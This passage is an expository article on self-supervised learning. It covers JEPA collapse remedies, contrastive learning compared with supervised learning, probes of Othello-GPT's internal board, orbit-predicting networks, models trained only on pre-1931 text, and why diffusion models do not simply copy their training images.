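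The approach works well on video. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video and reached 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising movements. After further training on fewer than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, it could plan movements for real robot arms without training on the specific task. *Orca* (2026) lists several successors, including V-JEPA 2.1, which better represents fine detail and interactions in video, and Causal-JEPA, which hides whole objects instead of patches.

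### How representations collapse

The JEPA loss can be zero even when the representation is useless. This can happen if both encoders output the same list of numbers for every input, because the predictor can then always be right. *VJEPA* (2026) defines collapse as $f_\theta(x) = c$ for every input $x$, where $c$ is a constant. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this complete collapse and distinguishes it from dimensional collapse, in which the representations still vary but only in a few of the available dimensions.

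A language model can't get a low loss by collapsing to the same representation for every context. The text fixes the next word, and a collapsed model would make the same prediction everywhere. Balestriero and LeCun make the same point about labels and about reconstructing pixels. Collapse is a danger when the model also computes its own target.

Negative pairs prevent complete collapse in contrastive learning. If all representations were identical, every similarity would be 1, the fraction in the InfoNCE loss would be $1/B$, and the loss would be $\log B$. For a batch of 256, that is about 5.5, the same as guessing.

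JEPAs usually use a slowly changing copy of the context encoder as the target encoder. Its parameters are an average of the context encoder's recent parameters, updated as $\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta$ with $m$ close to 1, and gradient descent adjusts only the other parts of the network. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) explains that the predictor must therefore keep adjusting to a target that keeps changing. The collapsed solution still has a loss of zero, so the slow copy only makes training less likely to end up there.

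A third remedy sorts the data into clusters and keeps the clusters about equally full. Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, analyse methods in which a teacher network assigns each image to clusters and a student network learns to match the assignments. They derive a rule that divides the teacher's probability for each cluster by the share of the data already in it. This raises the probability of nearly empty clusters, so the data can't all end up in one.

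Balestriero and LeCun compare this collection of safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. Their own method, LeJEPA, drops the slow copy and adds one penalty:

$$L = \frac{1}{nVd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \lVert u_i^v - m_i \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega$$

The first term pulls the representations of the $V$ versions of each image towards their average $m_i$. Here $u_i^v$ is the representation of version $v$ of image $i$, $n$ is the number of images and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the representations spread out. It projects them onto randomly chosen directions and measures how far the distribution of each projection is from a standard bell curve. If all the representations were identical, each projection would have only a single value and the penalty would be large. A LeJEPA model reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with its parameters frozen and a simple classifier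 on top.

A year later, Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, showed that the penalty can miss dimensional collapse. They built batches of 256 representations that had 64 dimensions but varied in only 48 of them. Every such batch passed as properly spread out, as did 90% of the batches that varied in only 32. Adding more random directions didn't help, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 did. Their replacement penalty, which treats the length and direction of each representation separately, matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data and finished 1.8 points higher.

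There is also some theory of why the older remedies work. De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, analysed JEPA training close to the collapsed state and found that a driving force away from it competes with a decay back towards it. Slow copies, the share of the input that is hidden and the scale of the predictor all shift the balance. The predicted boundary between collapse and learning held in more than 800 configurations, all on tabular data. *VJEPA* proves that, for its loss, a collapsed context encoder can't be optimal. But the proof assumes that the target encoder gives different outputs for some inputs, so it doesn't cover the case where both encoders collapse together.

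### Does training without labels work as well?

In 2021, LeCun argued for self-supervised learning on the grounds that nobody can label everything in the world, and that some tasks, such as translating rare languages, have too little labelled data. He also pointed to how people learn. A small child can recognise cows after seeing a few drawings, and a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, because both already know a lot about how the world works. Babies get most of that knowledge by watching. LeCun called this common sense the "dark matter" of AI and considered self-supervised learning one of the most promising ways to approximate it.

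According to the post, the method had helped much more with language than with images. By 2025 it had caught up on images. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on images alone. The model learned to produce matching representations for different crops of an image and to predict the representations of hidden patches. Its loss also included a small penalty that spreads the representations out.

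They then froze the model and, for each test, used labelled examples to train one linear layer on its representations. The labels were necessary because a model trained on images alone doesn't learn the names of things. The table compares this model with two models trained on images and their captions, which Siméoni and colleagues call weakly supervised, and with one trained on labels. ObjectNet consists of deliberately difficult photographs. In ADE20k, the model must assign a category to every pixel, and the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones.

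| Model | What it trained on | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ObjectNet accuracy (%) | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images only | 88.4 | 79.0 | 55.9 |
| Perception Encoder | images and captions | 89.3 | 80.2 | 38.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | images and captions | 89.1 | 78.6 | 42.7 |
| ViT-22B | images and labels | 89.5 | 74.3 | not given |

(The ViT-22B figures come from a slightly different test procedure.)

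DINOv3 scores about a point lower than SigLIP 2 on ImageNet and far higher on ADE20k. Training without labels doesn't necessarily explain that lead, because Web-DINO, another self-supervised model of about the same size, scored 42.7 on ADE20k, the same as SigLIP 2. Part of the lead probably comes from a method DINOv3 uses to fix a problem in long training runs, in which the representations of individual patches get worse while those of whole images keep improving.

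People also influenced DINOv3's training data, although nobody labelled the images for it. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion Instagram images and used software to select 1.7 billion that covered visual concepts evenly. They added images that resembled those in standard datasets, and one batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet, without its labels. In shorter training runs, these choices raised the score on a test of recognising plant and animal species from 70.1% with the unselected images to 87.0% with the full mixture.

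### One loss, different targets

All of these methods fit the usual loss for supervised learning, which averages $-\log p_\theta(\text{target} \mid \text{input})$ over the training examples. They differ in what the target is and where it comes from:

| Method | Input | Target | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole classifier | a photograph | "benign" or "malignant" | a biopsy |
| Next-token prediction | the text so far | the next token | the same text |
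| Masked prediction | a text with gaps | the hidden tokens | the same text |
| Contrastive learning | one version of a picture | which picture in the batch is its partner | the software that made the versions |
| JEPA | the visible part | a representation of the hidden part | the target encoder |

InfoNCE is the ordinary classification loss with $B$ categories, because its fraction is a softmax over the $B$ pictures in the batch. Squared error is also minus the log of a probability density, up to constants, if the model's prediction is treated as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width. Minus the log of the target's density is then the squared distance between the prediction and the target multiplied by a constant, plus another constant.

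For a language model, supervised and self-supervised learning differ only in where the target comes from. If a person reads "The old bridge across the river collapsed during the" and types "storm" as the next word, the training example is labelled, and the learning is supervised by the usual definition. But the loss is the same as when "storm" is taken from the text itself, and gradient descent changes every parameter by the same amount.

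The same training run, in which a model learns to predict photo captions, could count as supervised or self-supervised depending on what one considers the data. If the data are photographs, a caption comes from outside them and counts as a label, but if the data are web pages, the caption is part of the page and predicting it is self-supervised.

JEPAs and the clustering methods are a partial exception, because their targets change during training. Kittler and colleagues describe their version as supervised learning in which the model has to learn the teacher's answers as well as the student's. This is a real mathematical difference, and it is why these methods can collapse and still have a low loss, while a mole classifier trained on both diagnoses can't. But JEPAs differ from next-token prediction in this way as much as they differ from supervised learning.

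### Contrastive learning as approximate supervision

Two lines of work from 2025 make the connection more precise for contrastive learning. Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, starts from a supervised goal. Each label has a prototype, which is the average representation of all images with that label. Training should pull an image towards its own label's prototype $\mu_y$ and push it away from the most similar prototype of any other label:

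$$\min_\theta\; -s(f_\theta(x), \mu_y) + \lambda \max_{y' \neq y} s(f_\theta(x), \mu_{y'})$$

Computing $\mu_y$ requires labels, so Lee replaces it with the average representation of altered versions of the same image, reasoning that a cropped photo of a dog still shows a dog. Lee then proves an upper bound for each of the two terms. The first bound uses the fact that the similarity to an average is at least as high as the average similarity to the individual versions. The second replaces the maximum with a smooth function of the similarities to all the other images. Adding the two bounds gives a loss of nearly the same form as InfoNCE. The proof assumes that every label is equally common and that the alterations don't distort the image too much.

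The weakest step is replacing the true prototype with a substitute, because Lee measures the gap between them but doesn't bound it. Lee trained models with six sets of alterations and measured this gap for each. The smallest gap went with the highest accuracy, and larger gaps tended to go with lower accuracy. The assumption that labels are equally common also mattered. With the same number of training images, accuracy was 20.8% when all categories were equally common and 13.7% when a few dominated.

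Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare two losses directly. One is a version of the contrastive loss without labels, in which every other image in the dataset is a negative. The other uses labels for a single purpose, which is to remove images of the same class from the negatives, so that it no longer pushes two dogs apart. For $C$ classes of equal size, they prove that

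$$0 \le L_{\text{without labels}} - L_{\text{with labels}} \le \log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so every term in the denominator lies between $1/e$ and $e$. With $C$ classes, same-class images make up only about one in $C$ of the terms, which limits how much they can add even if each of them is as large as possible and all the others are as small as possible. At a temperature of 1, the bound is about 0.60 for ten classes, 0.07 for a hundred and 0.007 for a thousand. At Lee's temperature of 0.5, $e^4$ replaces $e^2$, and the bound for ten classes rises to almost 2.

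In their experiments on standard image collections, the gap between the losses stayed under the bound and shrank as the number of classes grew. But the model trained with labels was more accurate. With 100 labelled examples per class for the final classifier, it got 73.7% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, while the model trained without labels got 61.7%. On mini-ImageNet the figures were 81.3% and 72.9%.

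The theorem also can't explain why contrastive models form groups that match categories people care about, such as dogs. Luthra and colleagues note that it holds for any way of dividing the images into classes of that size. If you shuffled the labels at random, the two losses would be just as close. The match has to come from the alterations, the images and the model's inductive bias.

In a follow-up, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) tested whether the models themselves are alike. They trained models with and without labels from the same starting parameters, on the same batches with the same alterations. They compared the representations with a measure called CKA, which is 1 if two models represent the same pattern of similarities among the images. After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, the model without labels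 had a CKA of 0.87 with the model that used labels only to remove negatives. Its CKA was 0.043 with a standard supervised contrastive model, which is also trained to give images with the same label similar representations. Even in the similar pair, the parameters drifted far apart, and the representations became less similar when training went on much longer. The researchers also proved a lower bound on the similarity of the representations, but acknowledged that it can become meaningless after the first few passes of large-scale training.

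So contrastive learning closely resembles a supervised method that makes very little use of its labels, much more than it resembles ordinary supervised learning. On Tiny-ImageNet, a classifier trained on the representations learned without labels reached 44.6% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the closely related supervised method and 52.6% for ordinary training on the category labels. The results support the claim that there is no sharp line between supervised and self-supervised learning, but labels can still add a lot of information.

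### Why some researchers call language models "supervised"

The terms cause a lot of confusion. In *Supervised learning confusion*, a thread on the forum of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, a beginner has heard in a course that developers build language models "by using supervised learning to repeatedly predict the next word", but has read elsewhere that the training is unsupervised and self-supervised. Raschka explains that next-token prediction turns text into "a supervised learning problem", and that people call it self-supervised because the targets come from the text.

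Both "supervised" and "self-supervised" are accurate. "Supervised" describes the loss, which penalizes the model for missing the correct answer for an input, and "self-supervised" describes where that answer comes from. "Unsupervised" is the worst of the three terms, and Facebook AI's post called it misleading because the model gets far more feedback than in standard supervised learning. A label with 1,000 possible values carries at most about 10 bits of information. An article of 1,000 tokens supplies 999 targets, and with a vocabulary of 250,624 each could carry up to 18 bits, although most words are too predictable to carry that much.

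The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) reports a talk by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton counts every large language model as trained by supervised learning and argues that such models can't make genuinely new discoveries because they don't evaluate what they produce. Calling pretraining self-supervised doesn't refute him, because his argument depends only on the premise that training rewards matching given examples, which is true under either name. But the word "supervised" doesn't support his conclusion either, since a supervised model picked out halicin as a likely antibiotic and laboratory tests did the evaluating.

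### What does differ

In supervised learning, people choose the question and usually the list of answers, whereas in self-supervised learning they choose which part of the data to hide, and the hidden part is the answer. This loosens the restriction that Ratti objected to. Nobody gave DINOv3 a list of categories, so its representations can group images by a feature that has no name yet. Experiments are needed to find out what such models do learn from unlabelled data.

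People's concepts still shape what the model learns. Lee notes that choosing the alterations is a kind of supervision. If the software changes the colours of a photograph and training treats the two versions as the same, the model learns to ignore colour. That is sensible for telling dogs from cats but would be a mistake for judging whether tomatoes are ripe. A language model's data consist largely of human writing, in which people have already divided the world into concepts. Ratti's objection therefore has less force against a model that learns from raw video than against one that learns from text.

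The amount of usable data differs too, most of all for text. At one label a second, one annotator would need about 480,000 years to supply the 15.1 trillion targets in the first round of pretraining for the largest K2-Horizon model. For images the contrast is smaller. ViT-22B trained on a labelled collection of three to four billion images, about twice as many as DINOv3's selected set, although *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) calls labelled image collections inherently limited in scale and diversity. More data bears on novelty only indirectly. It gives a model more ideas to combine, which matters for what Boden calls combinational novelty, but also makes it harder to show that a good idea in the output wasn't already in the training set.

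The size of the output space bears on novelty most directly. A mole classifier has two possible answers. A language model also chooses from a fixed list at each step, but it adds its choice to the text and chooses again, so the probability of a whole text is a product:

$$p_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The model can therefore still express a concept that isn't in its vocabulary by writing a definition several sentences long, which a classifier can't do. The training loss favours texts that resemble the data, but it doesn't confine the model to texts in the data.

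This large space of possible outputs doesn't come from the absence of labels. AlphaFold can output a protein shape that no one has measured, even though it learned from labels. DINOv3 trained without them and outputs only lists of numbers for each image. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model can still write every text it could write before.

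## What do models learn from unlabelled data that nobody told them?

What a model learns from unlabelled data appears in its representations, which are long lists of unnamed numbers. Researchers can search those numbers for a particular piece of information, or train a model on incomplete records and check whether it infers something the records left out.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's internal numbers. The researcher runs the model on many inputs, records the representation $h$ at one layer for each, and labels each input with the true value of the property. Ordinary supervised learning then fits the probe while the model itself stays frozen. The simplest kind is linear:

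$$p(k \mid h) = \text{softmax}_k(Wh + b)$$

Only $W$ and $b$ change during training. If the probe does well on new inputs, $h$ contains the information in a form that weighted sums can extract.

A probe's high accuracy doesn't prove that the model computes or uses the property. A probe with layers of its own might compute the property itself from simpler information in $h$. The information can also be present in $h$ without affecting anything the model does. To check whether it has an effect, researchers use an intervention, in which they change $h$ so that the probe gives a different value, let the model finish its computation, and see whether the model's output changes to match.

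### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known probes are those Kenneth Li and colleagues used in 2022 on Othello-GPT, a network they had trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on colours all over the board, which keep changing.

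OthelloGPT has 25 million parameters, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). It was trained on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5, F6", and never saw a board or the rules. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-tested the released network, reports that it made a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions. It might have done this by tracking the board or by learning superficial patterns in the order of moves.

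Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were right 88% to 98% of the time, and linear ones 76% to 79%. When they edited those numbers to flip a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probes may have computed the board themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely answered it in 2023. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and found that a linear probe could then recover the board. Editing along the linear directions also changed the predicted moves. Earlier linear probes had struggled because the network represented discs as "mine" or the opponent's, rather than as black or white, which its makers had first looked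 for. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe for "black" would have to reverse its sign at every move.

Probe accuracy also calls for caution because a probe could get every empty square right, and every disc that has kept its original colour, without working out a single flip. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore computes a baseline accuracy using only which squares have been played, by whom and how long ago. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence that the network tracks the flips. The claim that it does holds up best with the "mine or yours" coding.

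Other networks learn the board too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and report up to 99% accuracy for all of them in an unsupervised version of the test. The models also learned very similar board features.

So a model can form an internal picture of something its data never show directly. This counts against the idea that models trained on prediction learn only surface patterns. But people already understood the Othello board, and the researchers found the model's picture of it because they knew what to look for.

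### What training keeps and what it loses

The network needed information about the board to predict moves, which is probably why it kept that information. In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically that when a method compares two altered versions of an image, the representation keeps whatever is most stable from one version to the other.

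Suppose we crop and recolour photographs of faces to make two versions of each. These changes flip whether the face appears to be smiling in one version out of twenty, and whether the hair appears dark or fair in two out of five. We score each property as $+1$ or $-1$, with both values equally common. If each version is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the other, the correlation between the versions is $(1-2q)^2$, which is 0.81 for the smile and 0.04 for the hair colour. A representation with little capacity will keep the smile and lose the hair colour, even though neither was labelled.

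In general, Luthra and colleagues rank all the patterns in the images by this kind of stability. They prove that the best representation with $r$ numbers captures the top $r$ patterns. How well a yes-or-no property survives is then

$$B_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j^2$$

where $\beta_j$ is the overlap between the property and the $j$-th most stable pattern. A value near 1 means the property is almost fully preserved, and 0 means it is gone. The spread of the two groups along the line between their averages, relative to the squared distance between those averages, is $(1-B_r)/(2B_r)$. At $B_r = 0.9$ this is about 0.06, so a few labelled examples are enough to separate the groups. At $B_r = 0.1$ it is 4.5, and the groups overlap hopelessly.

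They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The best-preserved attributes scored close to 1 with representations of moderate size, while the average over all 40 was lower. They also estimated the stable patterns from unlabelled pairs of images and used them to predict how much of each attribute a model had kept, with a median error below 0.05 for models pretrained on ImageNet. The theory assumes ideal training and properties that split the images evenly, and it doesn't cover next-token prediction.

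The result refines Lee's remark that alterations are a kind of supervision. The model may well form a group that has no name, but only around a feature that the alterations preserve.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn the law that explains them.

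Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

To find out what the network had learned, they didn't use an ordinary probe, because many different descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same numbers, and a probe can't tell which of them the model relies on. They looked at how the network generalises from very little data. Their method, the inductive bias probe, starts from a proposed world model, which assigns each input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$. For Othello the state is the board, and for orbits it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invent many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tune a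 fresh copy of the network on each, and compare its answers on other inputs. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the answer after training on dataset $D$, the two scores for yes-or-no answers are

$$R = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$S = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

A network that has learned the world model should treat two routes to the same state alike, which makes $R$ high, and should usually distinguish different states, which makes $S$ high. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For orbits, where the answers are continuous, they use a version that measures how well one answer predicts another.

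The orbit network did poorly. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, and used software to find the formula that best matched its predictions. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The same procedure found the right law when they applied it to a simple model that had the true masses and distances.

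A planet's path gives almost no information about its own mass, so expecting the network to infer the force from the path alone would have been unfair. The researchers therefore gave it the true force at two points of each test orbit, leaving only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another wrong law.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to Othello. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.703 on $R$ and 0.624 on $S$ after training on 20 million games. An untrained copy scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training on games had not strengthened the network's tendency to rely on the state of the board. For the four other types of network, training on games raised $R$ but lowered $S$. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often a wrong board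 with the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had retained only as much information about the board as their training task required.

This is consistent with the earlier interventions, which showed that a representation of the board drives Othello-GPT's next move. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network relies on the board when it learns something else. Othello-GPT was also more skilled, with top predictions that were almost always legal, compared with about 90% of the time for Vafa and colleagues' networks.

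In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the orbit failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token with random initial numbers, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. It never fully recovered the map of space, and without an accurate map it couldn't compute distances. In simpler experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of data to the power 1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally accurate map.

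They fixed this by feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's version they also had to limit how far back it could look. For short time steps,

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, GM\, \frac{r_t}{\lVert r_t \rVert^3}$$

so the last two positions are enough to compute the next one, provided the network works out the force. With a long history available, it can continue the curve and never needs the force. With a short one, Liu and colleagues found representations of Newtonian force inside the network.

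Their result shows that networks of this type can learn a physical law by training on prediction, which refutes the strong reading of Vafa's study. It also shows how much the outcome depends on inductive bias. None of the three changes involves gravity, but people who already knew Newton's answer picked them, and someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know in advance how much history to hide from the network. The benchmark was also easier because every planet circled a sun of the same mass.

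### Looking for discoveries after a cut-off date

A more direct test is to train a model only on records up to a certain date and see whether it can predict what came later. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did this in a 2019 *Nature* paper with 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science. They used Word2vec, an early self-supervised method that gives each word a list of numbers (200 in this case) and adjusts them to help predict neighbouring words. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists.

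They then ranked materials by how similar their numbers were to those of the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A material can rank high even if no abstract mentions it together with that word, because both appear near the same other terms.

For the back-test, Tshitoyan and colleagues retrained the method on 18 historical versions of the data, each ending in a different year from 2000 onwards. They took the top 50 materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics and followed them through the later literature. On average, these were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within five years. They were three times as likely as random materials with a suitable electronic structure, which is a fairer comparison. The compound CuGaTe₂, now among the better thermoelectrics, reached the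 top five in the ranking four years before researchers reported it in 2012.

A prediction counted as a success if someone later studied the material, even if it didn't work well. Part of the success may therefore have come from predicting what chemists would try next. Still, a simple method found useful knowledge in the abstracts that no single author had written down. In Boden's terms this is exploratory novelty, because the concept of a thermoelectric was already in the text.

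### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose using such rediscoveries as a general test of whether AI can produce transformative science.

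A current model can't take the test, because it has read about relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that prompting a model to act as if it were an earlier year does not reliably remove its later knowledge, so researchers have to train new models on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of these models, including Ranke-4B, whose models have cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has one model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

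Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led to modern physics. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. As 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the idea, and most of its attempts failed. Hla also supplied the thought experiment about a man in a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity, and this gives away a good part of the answer. (Hassabis's cut-off would give it away too, because Einstein published the underlying principle in 1907.)

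*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest model of this kind in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine and colleagues tested some of these models on writing short programs in Python, a computer language from the 1990s, with a few examples in the prompt. All the correct programs were one line long or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. But the test counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts works, so talkie may have made the right edit by luck.

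Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, give a better idea of how capable these models are. They asked several models about historical events from before and after the cut-off. A strict pass required the right year and some correct information beyond the question, while a lenient pass did not require the year.

| Model | Last year of text | Parameters (billions) | Earlier events, strict (%) | Later events, strict (%) | Later events, lenient (%) |
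|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The best model had learned about a third of the events it should have, and the other two about one in sixteen. A failure to find relativity is therefore weak evidence against self-supervised learning, because these models have barely learned what physicists in 1900 already knew. Old text is scarce, and much of it is garbled. In one comparison by Levine and colleagues, training on text from ordinary scanning software was 30% as efficient as training on copies typed by people, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

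### How later text gets in

Later text that leaks into the training data can make a memory look like a discovery. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version could give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later text gets in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, and through files with the wrong date. Newer scanning software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

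Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from the training text for TypewriterLM, but it still produced an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the answer to a journal that the catalogue dated by its first volume, which let issues from decades later pass the filter. Fine-tuning can also introduce modern knowledge, since developers often use a modern model to write or grade the example answers. To limit this, they allowed only answers built from the words of a pre-1913 source, plus a short list of function words.

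A cut-off isn't sharp even when the dates are right. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, measured how improbable each year's events in later histories were under the model. Improbability rose gradually, as "a ramp, not a step", and began rising before 1840 because the court chronicles that make up most of the material for that period stop in 1820. Leakage also affects tests of recent science. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that most scientific language models mix text from different periods, so they learn later terms and associations, which can make them seem better at prediction than they are. Tshitoyan and colleagues avoided this by training a new model from scratch for each cut-off.

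Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model would fail the relativity test even with perfect data. Induction generalises from many observations, and Einstein had too few. Deduction derives consequences from premises, but it can't produce the premises themselves. The theory therefore needed abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Zahavy thinks that a language model could plausibly do the deductions if given the premises, but that it has no mechanism for finding them.

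The history supports the first part of this argument better than the second. A language model's data include the arguments, analogies and half-finished theories of the time as well as measurements, and the model can write down any premise that fits into words. Whether it would give the right premise enough probability, and recognise it among the wrong ones, is an empirical question. Hla's model wrote something close to the right idea about light and then did nothing with it, which suggests that recognising a good idea may be at least as hard for these models as producing one.

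## If training rewards matching the data, why are the outputs not copies?

Training seems to push a model toward repeating its training data, because the loss is lowest when the predictions match the examples. For diffusion models, a widely used kind of image generator, researchers can prove that a model with the lowest possible loss would only reproduce its training images. Yet real diffusion models routinely make new images, so something must keep them from reaching that minimum.

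### The perfect image generator is a copier

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture. To train one, software takes an image $x$, shrinks its pixel values and adds noise, giving $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t z$, where $z$ is random noise and $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (only noise). The network estimates $x$ from $x_t$, and the loss is the squared error. This is self-supervised learning, because the target is the image itself. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, gets the network's estimate of the clean image, moves a small step towards it and repeats with a little less noise each time.

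The best estimate under squared error is an average, as it was for the cat that could face left or right. Here it is an average of all $N$ training images, each weighted by the chance that it was the source of the noisy one. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the formula:

$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t - \alpha_t x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\lVert x_t - \alpha_t x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

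Suppose there are two training images of one pixel each, black (−1) and white (+1), and the noisy pixel has the value 0.2. This example ignores the shrinking to keep the arithmetic simple. With a lot of noise ($\sigma_t = 1$), white gets a weight of 60% and black 40%, so the estimate is grey, at about 0.2. With less noise ($\sigma_t = 0.3$), white gets 98.8% and the estimate is 0.98.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes this as positive feedback. The closer the picture gets to one training image, the more weight that image receives and the more strongly the process moves the picture toward it. The process therefore ends on a training image, and the starting noise only affects which one.

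A supervised model such as a mole classifier can fit every label in its training set and still do well on the next patient, because those labels don't determine its output for other photographs. In diffusion training, the noise can turn any training image into any other picture, so the loss determines the best output for every possible input. Marion and Wu (2026) centre *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* on this contrast, arguing that memorising and generalising can coexist in supervised learning but not in a diffusion model.

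Marion and Wu also distinguish novelty from fidelity, which people often group together as "generalisation". Novelty means the outputs aren't copies, and fidelity means they resemble real data. A model that produced pure static would have perfect novelty and no fidelity. It is easy to explain why an imperfect model doesn't copy, but much harder to explain why its mistakes look like good pictures.

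### Mosaics of training images

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation starts from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch around it, a restriction called locality. A second restriction, equivariance, means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network has no information about where in the picture a patch lies.

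They then worked out the best possible estimate under each restriction. The formula stays almost the same, but with locality each pixel gets its own weights, based on how well the patch around it matches patches in the training images.

| Restriction | What the best possible model generates |
|---|---|
| None | training images |
| Equivariance | training images, possibly shifted |
| Locality | mosaics of training patches, each in its original position |
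| Both | mosaics of training patches from any position |

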